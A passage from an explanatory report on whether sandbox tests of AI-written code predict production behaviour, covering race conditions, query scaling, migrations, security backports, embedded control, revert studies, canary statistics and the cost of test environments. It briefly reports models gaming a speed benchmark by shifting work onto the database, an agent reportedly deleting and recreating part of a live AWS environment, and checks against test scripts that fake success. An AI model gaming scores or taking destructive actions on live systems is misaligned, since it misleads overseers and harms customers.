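A *model checker* goes further and tries every possible order, up to set limits. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) used one on Java programs that 23 models wrote for 115 concurrency problems. Of Claude Opus 4.1's programs, 78 passed, seven had race conditions and five could *deadlock*, meaning that threads wait for each other forever. The researchers then read 115 of the passing programs, from all the models, and judged 106 correct. Four of the other nine passed the wrong variables between parts of the program, which trying more orders won't expose if nothing checks the values. The method also works only for small programs, because the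 number of possible orders grows quickly. The researchers limited the number of threads and left out problems that used a database.

Developers of larger programs can still get some of the benefit. *Fray* (2025) describes a tool that runs existing Java tests under controlled thread schedules and replays any failing schedule to reproduce the failure. The tests also have to access the data that threads share. In *ConCovUp* (2026), program analysis helped agents write tests that covered 68.1% of the shared-memory accesses in nine libraries, compared with 36.6% for Claude Code alone.

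Race conditions can also occur between machines. In October 2025, one of them made DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, unreachable for many customers in its Northern Virginia region for almost three hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the fault was in the automation that manages DynamoDB's network addresses. One program regularly produced new plans, which listed the servers that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, called Enactors, applied these plans independently of each other. The failure developed in four steps:

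1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which left DynamoDB with no addresses.

The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. The published cause was a defect in this automation, not AI-written code, but AI-written code can contain the same mistake. Like the payment processes, the first Enactor read information that changed before the Enactor acted on it. The fault would not have appeared in a sandbox with one Enactor, or with three running at normal speed. A stress test could have exposed it, but only if someone had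 thought to delay an Enactor between its check and its update.

Agents that repair such faults have the same difficulty reproducing them. Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, followed Claude Code through eight database incidents at a company that sends marketing messages. The agent could run the application and its tests on a local database, and the tests covered 84% of the lines of code. Five incidents depended on concurrency, and the agent's first diagnosis or fix was wrong in all five. In one, it made the code retry after a deadlock, but each retry discarded unsaved work from an earlier step. The first fix worked in two of the other three incidents and relieved only the symptom in the third.

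Pinto attributes the false starts mainly to a lack of access to production, such as a live view of which process held which lock. But the agent also made reasoning errors in four of the five, and a cheaper open-weight model handled most of its requests. Pinto directed the agent and classified the incidents alone, so this is more a useful case history than a measurement. A local copy wasn't enough because the company could reproduce the volume of data, but not the many simultaneous jobs or the slow outside services that kept database locks open. Pinto suggests recording live traffic and replaying it against a copy of the system, and keeping a permanent log of locks so that the evidence doesn't disappear.

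### Performance at scale

After AWS restored DynamoDB's addresses, EC2, its service for renting servers, took another 11 hours to recover fully. One reason was that a management program had to renew its connection with every physical server, and there were so many that the new connections expired before it could finish. In a test with a few dozen servers, the program would presumably have finished in time. AWS said it would add new tests of this recovery procedure to its existing tests at scale.

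Database queries often have the same problem. Suppose a database can examine ten million rows, or pairs of rows, per second:

| What the query does | 1,000 rows | A billion rows |
|---|---|---|
| Finds one invoice through an index (a sorted list of where each row is) | 1 microsecond | 3 microseconds |
| Reads every invoice | 0.1 milliseconds | 100 seconds |
| Compares every invoice with every other to find duplicates | 0.1 seconds | About 3,200 years |

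All three queries return correct answers and would easily pass a sandbox test with a five-second limit. On the live table, only the query that uses the index is fast enough for a web page, and the search for duplicates never finishes.

Query time doesn't always grow in proportion to the amount of data, so testers can't predict production time by multiplying the time they measured in a sandbox. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) reports that one standard query took 13.3 times as long on a hundred times as much data, using the same cluster of machines. Fixed start-up costs probably account for much of the time on the smaller data set. Query time can also grow faster than the data, for instance when a table no longer fits in memory and the database has to keep reading from disk.

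Timing a query on a small table can reward inefficient code. *ProcArena* (2026) gave seven models 120 slow database procedures in each of two database languages and asked for faster versions that did the same thing. Most answers matched or beat the reference procedure, but two models gained speed by making the database do far more work. One averaged 1.51 for speed but only 0.18 for work, on scales where higher is better. Some answers did hundreds of times as much work as necessary, which added little time on the test table but would add a lot on a production one.

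Counting the rows that a query reads is therefore more informative in a sandbox than timing it. An easy further check is to run the query on 1,000 rows and again on 10,000. If the count rises a hundredfold, the work grows with the square of the table's size, and the query will almost certainly be too slow on a billion rows. Databases can also list the steps they would use to carry out a query without running it. Pinto suggests letting agents request this list from a live copy of the database, since a database may use a different method for a large table.

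*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents had proposed to public projects. Only 11% came with a performance test or benchmark, and projects accepted those fixes no more often than the others. Without a measurement, it is easy to mistake a temporary fix for a lasting one. In one of Pinto's incidents, a program ran out of memory because it loaded an entire audience of customers at once. Doubling the memory limit to 4 GB was a quick fix that stopped the crashes, but the program still loaded the whole audience at once, and the customer base was growing fast. Some load problems will appear only with real users, which is one reason to use a *canary release*, in which new code first receives a small share of live traffic.

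### Data migrations and infrastructure changes

A *data migration* changes stored data to suit new code. Suppose the invoice system stores amounts in euros, and a new version reads them as cents. A script multiplies every amount by 100. If it goes wrong in the sandbox, the tester restores the test database and tries again. In production, customers keep creating invoices, so restoring yesterday's backup would erase today's. If the script stops halfway and someone runs it again, half the amounts end up a hundred times too large.

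The live data may also contain things that nobody wrote down. Perhaps an earlier team already converted the invoices from 2014, or a few hundred rows have no currency. A test database built from the documentation won't include these rows, so the script will pass. Infrastructure can also have undocumented changes, such as a firewall port that an engineer opened by hand during an outage. A sandbox built from the configuration files won't have that port open, so code that resets the firewall will break nothing there but will cut off a customer in production.

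Some effects can't be reversed even with a perfect backup, such as a message reaching a customer's phone. In another of Pinto's incidents, a program saved a queue of messages before a later step had applied the usual checks. If that step failed, the system could send the unchecked messages anyway, and some customers might get the same message twice. The fix was to save the queue only after both steps had succeeded, so that a failure would undo everything before any message went out.

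Published measurements of how well agents carry out data migrations seem to be lacking. The closest evidence is about changes to networks. In *NetArena*, Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025) had five agents plan data-centre capacity, repair broken network routes and correct the rules that control which services may communicate. For the repairs, the agents' commands ran in emulated networks. On average, the agents got 24% of tasks right, and the best got less than 60%. They used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, so current agents would probably do much better.

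Zhou and colleagues' scoring method should stay useful for longer than the scores themselves. It checks whether the network ended up in the right state and, separately, whether every step on the way was safe. An agent that disconnects a working link, repairs the fault and reconnects the link reaches the right state, but would have caused an outage in a live network. Some agents reached correct results through unsafe steps, while others were so cautious that they failed to fix the problem in time. The researchers could judge repairs in the emulator because they had created each fault by altering a healthy network, so they knew what to restore. Operators of a live network may have no record of the healthy state.

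The most useful test is to run the migration script on a recent copy of the live data. The tester can compare the number of invoices and the sum of their amounts before and after, and measure how long the script blocks other users. The copy will contain personal data, so many companies mask it first, but careless masking can remove the unusual values that would break the script. The copy is also out of date as soon as customers add new data.

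Developers can also make the change easier to undo. The script can add a new column in cents instead of overwriting the amounts. The live code then writes to both columns for a few weeks while a program compares them, and the team deletes the old column only when the two columns agree. For servers and networks, a person can read the list of changes from Terraform's `plan` command before approving them, and might notice that one would delete the customer database.

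### Security patches

Ordinary tests check that a program does what it should for honest users. A security patch must also stop attackers from making the program do something else, even with inputs that nobody has thought of yet. Testing on samples of ordinary traffic doesn't help much, because an attacker will choose the one input in a billion that gets through.

One practical test is to attack the patched program. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting*, did this for tools that *backport* fixes, which means adapting a fix from one version of a program to another that people still use. They collected 634 recent cases, but ran the code for only 45. For each of these, they had a version that still built, a working test from the developers and an exploit that succeeded before the known fix and failed after it. They ran five tools on the 45 cases:

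| Tool | Passed the developers' test | Blocked the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| TSBPort | 8 | 7 |
| Mystique | 13 | 13 |
| PPatHF | 13 | 13 |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4o | 19 | 17 |
| PortGPT | 36 | 36 |

Three of the 89 patches that passed the test left the program open to attack, and every patch that blocked the exploit also passed the test. That gap is small, but in all 45 cases the developers had changed the tests when they fixed the vulnerability, and many of those tests were probably written to catch it. A test suite written before anyone discovered the vulnerability would almost certainly accept more bad patches.

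Running the code was also fairer than comparing its text with the known fix. In 12 of the cases, the fix needed restructuring to fit the other version. Only two of PortGPT's patches for these cases matched the developers' text exactly, but six blocked the exploit and passed the test.

Execution feedback helped PortGPT only a little. Yang and colleagues let it revise five of its failed patches for up to four rounds, using errors from the build, the exploit and the test, which raised its total from 36 successes to 37. PortGPT ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model might make better use of the errors. But the researchers found that many failed patches on the harder cases had missed related changes in other functions or files, and an error message from one place may not reveal all of those.

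Blocking one exploit doesn't prove that the vulnerability is fixed. Suppose an attacker can download other customers' invoices by putting `../` in a file name. A patch that rejects those three characters blocks the original exploit, but may still accept their encoded form, `%2e%2e%2f`. Testers can generate many variants of an exploit automatically and keep some of them hidden from the agent. An expert reviewer can go further and ask whether the program should accept file names from users at all.

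### Embedded software

Embedded software runs inside machines such as pumps, heaters and cars. Its results depend on physical processes, and a mistake can flood a room or burn out a heater, so developers usually test it on a simulated machine first.

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five control tasks. The models wrote software for the ESP32, a small computer on a chip. The emulator QEMU imitated the chip, and another program simulated the tank, heater or pressure vessel that the software controlled. In the easiest task, the software had to start a pump when a tank's level fell below 30, stop it above 80, and leave it as it was between those levels. It also had to stop the pump if the sensor sent no reading for more than a second.

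Each model attempted every task three times under each of four rules, for 420 runs. Hidden tests checked whether the final software was correct.

| What the agent could use | Passes, all models (of 105) | Passes, GPT-5.4 (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| One submission, no testing tools | 37 | 13 |
| Its own tests and simulated runs, then one submission | 39 | 14 |
| Several submissions, told only pass or fail | 48 | 15 |
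| Several submissions, with details of each failure | 56 | 14 |

Letting the agents test their own work added only two passes, which could easily be chance. Giving them results from the hidden tests helped more, though some of that gain may come from the extra submissions. Self-testing probably helped less because agents write weak tests. For example, an agent might test levels of 25 and 85 but not 50, where the correct action depends on what the pump was already doing.

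The simulator caught mistakes that are hard to see in the code. In one task, a heated chamber keeps warming after the heater switches off, so software that switches the heater at exactly the stated temperatures can look correct and still let the chamber exceed its 56 °C limit. A unit test with fixed temperature readings would miss this, because the readings don't respond to what the software does.

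The simulated sensors used by García-Carrasco and colleagues sent clean lines of text such as "SENSE LEVEL 25", so the software never had to read a noisy voltage. The researchers list other effects that only real hardware can fully reveal, including irregular sensor timing, communication delays, odd behaviour at start-up, interactions between connected devices, and the behaviour of the *watchdog*, a timer that restarts the chip if the software stops responding. Their simulator also behaves identically every time, which makes runs repeatable but means that a pass covers only the disturbances someone programmed.

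Their planned next step is *hardware in the loop*, in which the software runs on the real chip while a computer simulates the tank. The chip starts up, keeps time and restarts as it would in the finished product, but any flooding caused by a mistake is simulated. Checking for worn pumps, loose wires and drifting sensors still requires tests on the real machine, preferably with an independent safety cut-off.

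### Interfaces, maintainability and open-ended requests

Suppose a user asks an agent to make the invoice page easier to read. In a sandbox, the agent can open the page in a browser, click every button, measure whether the text has enough contrast, and compare screenshots to detect accidental changes. These checks can't establish whether the page is easier to read, because that depends on the user's judgement, and another user might disagree. The quickest useful check is often to show the user a screenshot, or two alternatives, before the agent writes the rest of the code.

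Maintainability, which is how easily developers can understand and change code later, is also partly a matter of judgement. METR's maintainers rejected some passing patches mainly for poor code quality. A clumsy patch may also cause no trouble until someone has to change it a year later.

Automatic tools can measure some aspects of code quality. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of two developers on 300 SWE-bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks, compared with 108 for Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek V3.2 also solved 133, compared with 79 for DeepSeek R1. The paper then compared patches only for tasks that both models from a developer had solved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. Two programs that scan code for security and maintenance problems found no significant difference between the older and newer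 models' patches. The newer models' patches used slightly more memory, and differences in processor time were small and inconsistent.

This doesn't show that the patches were equally good. Most pairs of patches got the same result from one of the scanners, so that scanner may be too coarse to rank short fixes. The prompt also specified only a working fix, and a model told to write simple, consistent code might do so. Still, the result means a higher pass rate is not evidence of cleaner code.

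Human review remains the main check on maintainability, and agents can make it easier by keeping each change small and explaining any unusual choice. A team can also ask a developer who hasn't seen the code to make a typical next change, such as adding a second currency to the invoices. If the developer has to edit the same calculation in six places, the code has a problem that its tests didn't show.

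An agent can turn part of an open-ended request into something checkable before it starts work. "Make invoicing faster" might mean that the page should load in under a second, or that a clerk should need fewer clicks. The agent can measure either one in a sandbox, but only the user can say which they meant.

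## What happens to the code in production

The maintainers in METR's study judged patches that nobody had used yet. Other researchers have followed code that projects accepted and counted how often developers later changed, repaired or removed it. These studies can detect faults that got past every earlier check, but only if someone noticed them and dealt with them in public.

### Following merged changes

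*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests to popular public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Five agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027. For each of 26,283 merged pull requests, Kraishan checked every commit over the next 90 days to the file the pull request had changed most. A pull request counted as reverted if any of those commit messages announced a revert.

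By this measure, developers reverted 6.1% of the merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those from humans and 14.5% of those from Devin, an agent that works with little supervision. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate. Revert rates varied more among the agents than between agents as a group and humans.

Kraishan also divided the number of follow-up commits by the size of the change. The median was 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for humans. Most of this gap comes from dividing by size. Claude Code's typical pull request changed 495 lines and the typical human one changed 52, so the medians work out to roughly 2.5 and 2.8 follow-up commits per pull request.

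The revert rates have problems too. A revert in a busy file may undo somebody else's change. Users choose which agent gets which task, so Codex may get easier ones. The human pull requests all came from 810 projects that agents had also worked on, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those projects. The comparison includes 17,756 pull requests from Codex alone, so at least 8,000 of them came from projects with no human pull requests to compare them with. Codex's low revert rate could partly reflect projects where reverts are rare.

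Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such choices matter. They followed 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects and re-ran approximate versions of five published studies, including Kraishan's. Once they allowed for differences between projects, no agent's follow-up commits differed significantly from the human level. They did not repeat the revert comparison, which also needs to allow for those differences.

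Their results for Devin depended on how they analyzed the data. They compared how soon developers modified Devin's lines and human lines across projects, in 22 ways. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses found that developers modified Devin's code sooner. When they allowed for the fact that lines in one project tend to change together, only three did, about as many as chance would produce. A single pull request supplied 41.7% of all Devin's lines. Within the 31 projects that had both kinds of code, they found no difference, but with so few projects they could have detected only a difference of roughly threefold or more. Copilot's code, by contrast, lasted longer than human code in the same projects. This may not mean it was better, since code can also survive because nobody uses it or dares to change it.

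The measured share of later changes that repair faults depends on how commits are classified. Simple keyword rules label any commit that starts with "fix:" as a repair, including one that only restyled 128 lines written by Devin. Rahman and colleagues instead used language models to classify the commits and corrected for the models' errors. By this method, about 24% of later modifications repaired a defect, whether the original code came from Devin, the more closely supervised agents or people.

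### Fixes traced to one change

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for repairs more directly. For each merged pull request, they searched the next 30 days for a later one that was labelled as a fix and edited one of the same files. They then used a Claude model to assess whether the later pull request repaired the specific change made in the earlier one. About 23% of the agents' merged pull requests had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one, so counting every candidate as a repair would have overstated the repair rate about fivefold.

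| Author | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) | Verified fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |

Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest rate of verified fixes. Developers may be repairing its mistakes instead of removing the whole change, or the two rates may measure different things. Either way, the table is a poor basis for choosing an agent. The last figure for Claude Code is based on 63 pull requests.

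To compare agents fairly with people, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a shorter period that covered both groups. In that period, 3.68% of the agents' merged pull requests and 2.34% of the human ones needed a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (margin of error 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes came within a week. For agents' work, the agent that opened the original pull request also opened 69.6% of the fixes, so part of the gap may come from a habit of merging early and correcting the code in a second pull request, where a person would have corrected the first one before merging.

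*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) reports a more favourable result. It compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from humans, all in Python projects. The agents' pull requests were about as likely as the humans' to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

I conclude only that agents' merged code does not need dramatically more repair than human code, and may need somewhat more. All four studies use the same public dataset, AIDev, and most of the changes they cover date from the first half of 2025, so the results describe agents that are now old. Merged code isn't always released, so some of it may never have run for a real user. None of the studies compared changes that an agent had run in a sandbox with changes that it hadn't, so we can't tell from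 them how many faults the sandbox prevented.

### How much of the new code the tests run

A project's tests can pass without running the lines that changed. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Of 4,387 pull requests in which agents changed program code, only 49.6% also changed a test. The researchers then ran the full test suites for 213 merged Java pull requests and 1,664 merged Python ones, and recorded which of the agents' new lines ran.

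The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the new lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In 1,079 of the Python pull requests (64.8%), they ran none. Agents changed tests in 605 of the Python pull requests, but those changes covered more of the new lines in only 136, mostly because the new tests ran other code. Even if all 136 had started with no coverage, no test ran any of the new lines in at least 943 of the 1,664 merged Python pull requests (57%), so a passing test run gives almost no information about that code.

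Error handling had the worst coverage. Tests missed 81% of the new Python lines in error-handling blocks and 86% in Java, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. These lines run when, for example, a billing service replies too slowly or rejects a request. A mock that always returns a successful reply immediately will never trigger them.

The researchers could only measure projects they managed to build, and the Java ones were smaller than average. Some tests may also have needed hardware or services that the rebuilt projects lacked. But coverage overstates how much the tests check. *Merged, Not Measured* found that when the agents' performance fixes came with tests, those tests usually also passed on the code before the fix.

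### Surveys of outages

Companies rarely publish their failures, so much of the public evidence about outages comes from surveys. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran one for Undo, which sells debugging tools (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the survey covered 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August 2026, all at large US and UK companies that develop critical software on complex codebases. Of these, 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage in the past six months linked to its use of AI coding tools.

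Three other companies that sell tools for checking or monitoring code have published similar results: Qodo in *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*, which used the polling firm Censuswide; New Relic in *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), which used Hanover Research; and Lightrun in *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026).

| Sponsor | Respondents | Reported result |
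|---|---|---|
| Undo | 300 engineering leaders, US and UK | 81% had an incident or outage "linked to" AI coding tools in six months |
| Qodo | 500 engineers and engineering leaders, US | 89% had at least one "AI-related" production incident |
| New Relic | 200 technology decision-makers, US | 78% see more incidents once AI-generated code ships |
| Lightrun | 200 reliability and operations leaders | 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production |

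Every sponsor benefits if readers worry about AI-written code. The survey answers may still be honest, but they can't be turned into a failure rate. Suppose each AI-written change has a chance *q* of causing an incident, and a company releases *m* of them in six months. If the changes are independent, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ. For this to equal 81%, *q* must be about 1.6% if the company releases 100 changes, but only 0.017% if it releases 10,000. The survey doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also gives no matching figure for human code, which presumably caused incidents at most of the same companies.

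"Linked to" is also vague. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, while Amazon says only one incident involved AI and that AI was not the cause. People inside one company can disagree about whether AI contributed to an incident, so an engineering leader's survey answer is unlikely to settle the question.

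Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* analyses two years of work records from 22,000 developers and says that bugs, incidents and rework are rising faster than output. Faros sells software for this kind of measurement. The rise could also have causes other than AI-generated code, such as hurried reviews.

### Incidents that got past the checks

Individual incidents can't give a rate either, but a good account of one can show exactly what a check missed.

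On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour. The deletion should have happened once, when the user came back (Willison, 2026), but a bug repeated it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repeat itself. According to Anthropic, the change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by its own staff.

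The many checks missed the bug mainly because they used new sessions. A test starts a new session and finishes in minutes, but this bug appeared only in a session that had been idle for an hour and then continued for several turns. A test could have set the clock forward, but only if its author had thought of it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One existed only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff had been using different builds from the public. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version and to release changes gradually, waiting to see whether problems appear.

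A fault that appears only under a certain load can go unnoticed for much longer. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, summarises Microsoft's initial report on an outage of Outlook and Teams in November 2026. In July, Microsoft had released a fix for the servers that receive requests to Microsoft 365. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and it ran worldwide for more than three months before that load occurred. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, and Woodruff describes the software as reviewed and tested in the traditional way. Its tests evidently didn't include that load. The DynamoDB failure of 2025 similarly required an unusual delay, which might not have occurred in three months of ordinary running either.

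Tech Brew (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour AWS outage in December 2025 after "deleting and then recreating" part of its environment. Amazon disputes this account and blames human error, and Fortune reports that engineers had allowed the tool to make the changes. On either account, the agent acted directly on a live system, so this was not a case of faulty code passing a sandbox test. A more realistic sandbox would not have helped unless someone had required the agent to use it. The obvious remedies are narrower permissions and human approval before any destructive action.

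### Replayed traffic and shadow runs

After the sandbox run, developers can keep checking the code in several steps, each closer to real use. In the transfer bound, each step reduces the distance between test and live inputs, the disagreement between sandbox and production, or both.

| Method | Inputs | Services the code calls | Who receives its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic replay | Recorded live requests | Copies or imitations | Nobody |
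| Shadow run | Live requests as they arrive | Real, usually for reading only | Nobody |
| Canary release | A share of live requests | Real | A few users |

*Traffic replay* records live requests and sends them to the new version in a sandbox. For the invoice function, a week of recordings would include refunds in their usual proportion, which would remove most of the 5% distance in the earlier example. The disagreement remains because the billing service is still an imitation. Its replies can also come from the recording, but only while the new code makes the same calls as the old code. If the new version requests a second page of invoices and the old one never did, the recording won't contain a reply.

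In a *shadow run*, the live system copies each request to the new version as it arrives. The user gets the old version's answer, and a program compares the two answers and then discards the new one. The new code runs with real data and real delays. But it must not repeat the old version's effects, or a shadow copy of a payment service would charge every customer twice. Developers therefore block everything the shadow version tries to write or send, which leaves those parts of the code unchecked. Shadow runs also add to the load on the billing service.

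Both methods use the old version's output as the expected result, which works best when the new version should behave identically. If the change is meant to alter some answers, someone has to specify which ones. Suppose the live invoice function combines invoices from the same month of different years, and the new version separates them. Totals should differ only for customers who have such invoices. A changed total for any other customer is worth investigating, and so is an unchanged total for one of these customers.

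### Canary releases

In a canary release, some users get the new version's answers, and the team withdraws the new version if it fails more often than the old one. How long the team takes to decide depends on how many requests it needs to tell a real rise in failures from chance.

Suppose the old version fails on a fraction *p*₁ of requests and the new one on *p*₂. The usual formula for the number of requests that each version needs is:

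*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the first factor is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.002995, and the divisor is 0.000001. This gives an *n* of about 23,500.

| Rise in failures | Requests per version | Time at 10,000 requests a day per version |
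|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | About 1,060 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 | 2.4 days |
| 0.1% to 0.15% | About 78,400 | 8 days |
| 0.1% to 0.11% | About 1.65 million | 165 days |

Detecting a rise in the failure rate that is half as large takes roughly four times as many requests, so a canary release quickly exposes a version that fails badly but may never expose one that is slightly worse. A small company with 1,000 requests a day would need 47 days to detect even a doubling of the failure rate, with half its customers on the new version. Replaying recorded requests will usually tell such a company more than a canary release.

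A large service could compare the canary with all its remaining traffic. This would measure the old version's failure rate almost exactly, so the canary would need only about 9,900 requests to detect a doubling of that rate. But servers that have run for weeks behave differently from newly started ones, so many teams start a fresh copy of the old version and give it the same share of traffic as the new one.

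Both figures are optimistic in practice. The formula assumes independent requests, but one customer with an odd invoice may send the same failing request 50 times, which is much weaker evidence than 50 independent failures. Checking the results every hour and stopping at the first significant difference also raises the chance of rejecting a sound version. Statistical methods designed for repeated checks correct for this, but they require more requests.

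A canary also needs a way to recognize wrong output, and counting error messages would not catch the invoice function that merges years. Nor would it have caught the Claude Code bug, which produced forgetful answers rather than errors. That bug did use up customers' allowances faster than usual, so a team monitoring allowance use might have noticed it. The Microsoft bug would have passed any canary of normal length, because it ran in full production for three months without the load that triggered it.

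### Feature flags and rollback

A *feature flag* is a setting that switches new code on or off without installing a new version. A team can install the new invoice function with the flag off, switch it on for its own staff, then for 1% of customers, and switch it off again within seconds if something goes wrong. But every flag doubles the number of possible configurations, so twenty flags allow more than a million, and nobody tests them all. One change can mask a fault in another, as happened when Anthropic's display experiment hid the bug from most of the sessions where staff might have seen it.

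*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. It restores the old code but not the data. If the new version has stored amounts in cents instead of euros for an hour, the old one will read €50 as €5,000. Developers can prevent this by making sure each version can correctly read what the next one writes, and by practising the rollback in a sandbox before the release.

### A simulator result that held up

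Results from a sandbox can also carry over well to production. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. DeepMind's 2025 paper on the system describes a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processor cores are free, those cores are stranded, because every job also needs memory. The rule scores each machine by how well the job's processor and memory needs match what the machine has left.

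AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator that used historical records of Google's jobs and machines. The team then tested it on more recent records that the search had not used. After Google put the rule into use, measurements across its data centres confirmed the simulator's result. On average, the rule recovers otherwise stranded capacity equal to 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

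This case was easier than most. The goal was a number that a program could compute, so the oracle was good. The simulator replayed real workloads, so its inputs were close to those in production. The rule was a few lines of arithmetic that engineers could read, and it called no outside services. The simulator and production agreed on an average, but rare failures would barely change an average, so the agreement doesn't rule them out. The company also chose to publish this success, so it shows that a simulator can predict production, but not how often simulators do.

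### Who bears the risk

Canary releases raise an ethical problem because they test new code on a small group of users, usually without their knowledge. Those users bear any harm, such as a failed payment, while everyone else benefits. Keeping the group small doesn't reduce the harm to each person in it.

Every release exposes users to whatever faults the sandbox missed, but a canary release exposes fewer users because it sends the new version only a small share of the traffic. For example, a service might receive a million requests a day and have a new version that fails on 0.2% of requests instead of 0.1%. A canary that receives 1% of the traffic would take 2.4 days to reach 23,500 requests and would cause about 24 extra failures. Releasing the new version to everyone for the same period would cause about 2,350 extra failures.

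I find this convincing when the alternative is a full release and the failures are small and easy to fix. It is much weaker when a team uses its customers to find bugs that an ordinary test would have caught. With AI-written code, the temptation to do this grows as changes become easier to produce than to check. The reply also depends on the team watching the right figures and acting on them, because otherwise a canary only delays the full release.

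Teams can make a gradual rollout fairer by starting with staff and volunteers, varying which customers get changes first, and compensating anyone who loses money. Staff and volunteers are not typical users, so a change still has to go to a random share of customers next. If a change might delete records or send money to the wrong account, even 1% of customers is too many, and the team should rehearse it first, as it would a data migration.

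## What faithful sandboxes cost

To test a risky change before it reaches customers, a team needs a sandbox that closely matches production. Someone has to build that environment, confirm that it accepts correct code and rejects faulty code, store it, run it, and keep it current as packages and services change. A closer match to production can also make the sandbox less safe.

### The accounts of OpenSWE

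OpenSWE is a collection of 45,320 environments for training coding agents, released in March 2026. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, report that they spent $891,000 on building and validating it, or about $20 per environment. Each one is a container that holds a Python project as it stood before a known fix, with a script that runs the relevant tests. Four AI agents produce it in a loop:

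1. The first agent reads the files most likely to explain the setup, such as the project's introduction and its lists of dependencies.
2. The second writes a Dockerfile, a recipe for building an *image*, which is the stored file system that containers start from.
3. The third writes the test script.
4. Ordinary software builds the image and runs the script twice. The tests must fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place.
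5. The fourth agent reads the logs. It checks that a pass is genuine and that the script doesn't just print the success code. After a failure, it sends a diagnosis to the agent responsible or abandons the task.

Much of the engineering went into avoiding repeated work. The team prepared a base image for each version of Python and kept local copies of the projects, so builds didn't depend on downloads from GitHub. It also reused each image until the recipe changed, which made a round of the loop five times as fast when only the test script needed revision.

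The agents started from about 572,000 proposed changes, and only one in 13 led to a validated environment. The cost per proposed change was therefore $1.56, and most of the $20 per validated environment went to failed attempts. The work took 64 machines about two weeks. A server of that size typically rents for a dollar or two an hour, so the machines should have cost less than $50,000. The team published no breakdown but probably spent most of the money on model calls.

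Fu and colleagues spent another $576,000 on sampling and curation. A model attempted every task four times, and the team kept its successful attempts on tasks it had solved once or twice. This removed tasks that were too easy or too hard to be useful for training. About 9,000 environments remained, at a total cost of about $163 each. A developer who only wants to check code has no reason to discard an environment because its task is easy, so $20 is the better estimate of what a checking environment costs.

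Neither sum buys a copy of production, because the containers hold a project's code and packages but not its live services, data or load. For the invoice function, $20 would buy a place to run the tests, but without the billing service. Validation against a known fix also leaves weak tests in place. One issue required a program to check all of a long identifier, but the test passed if the program checked only the first seven characters.

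### How often automatic setup succeeds

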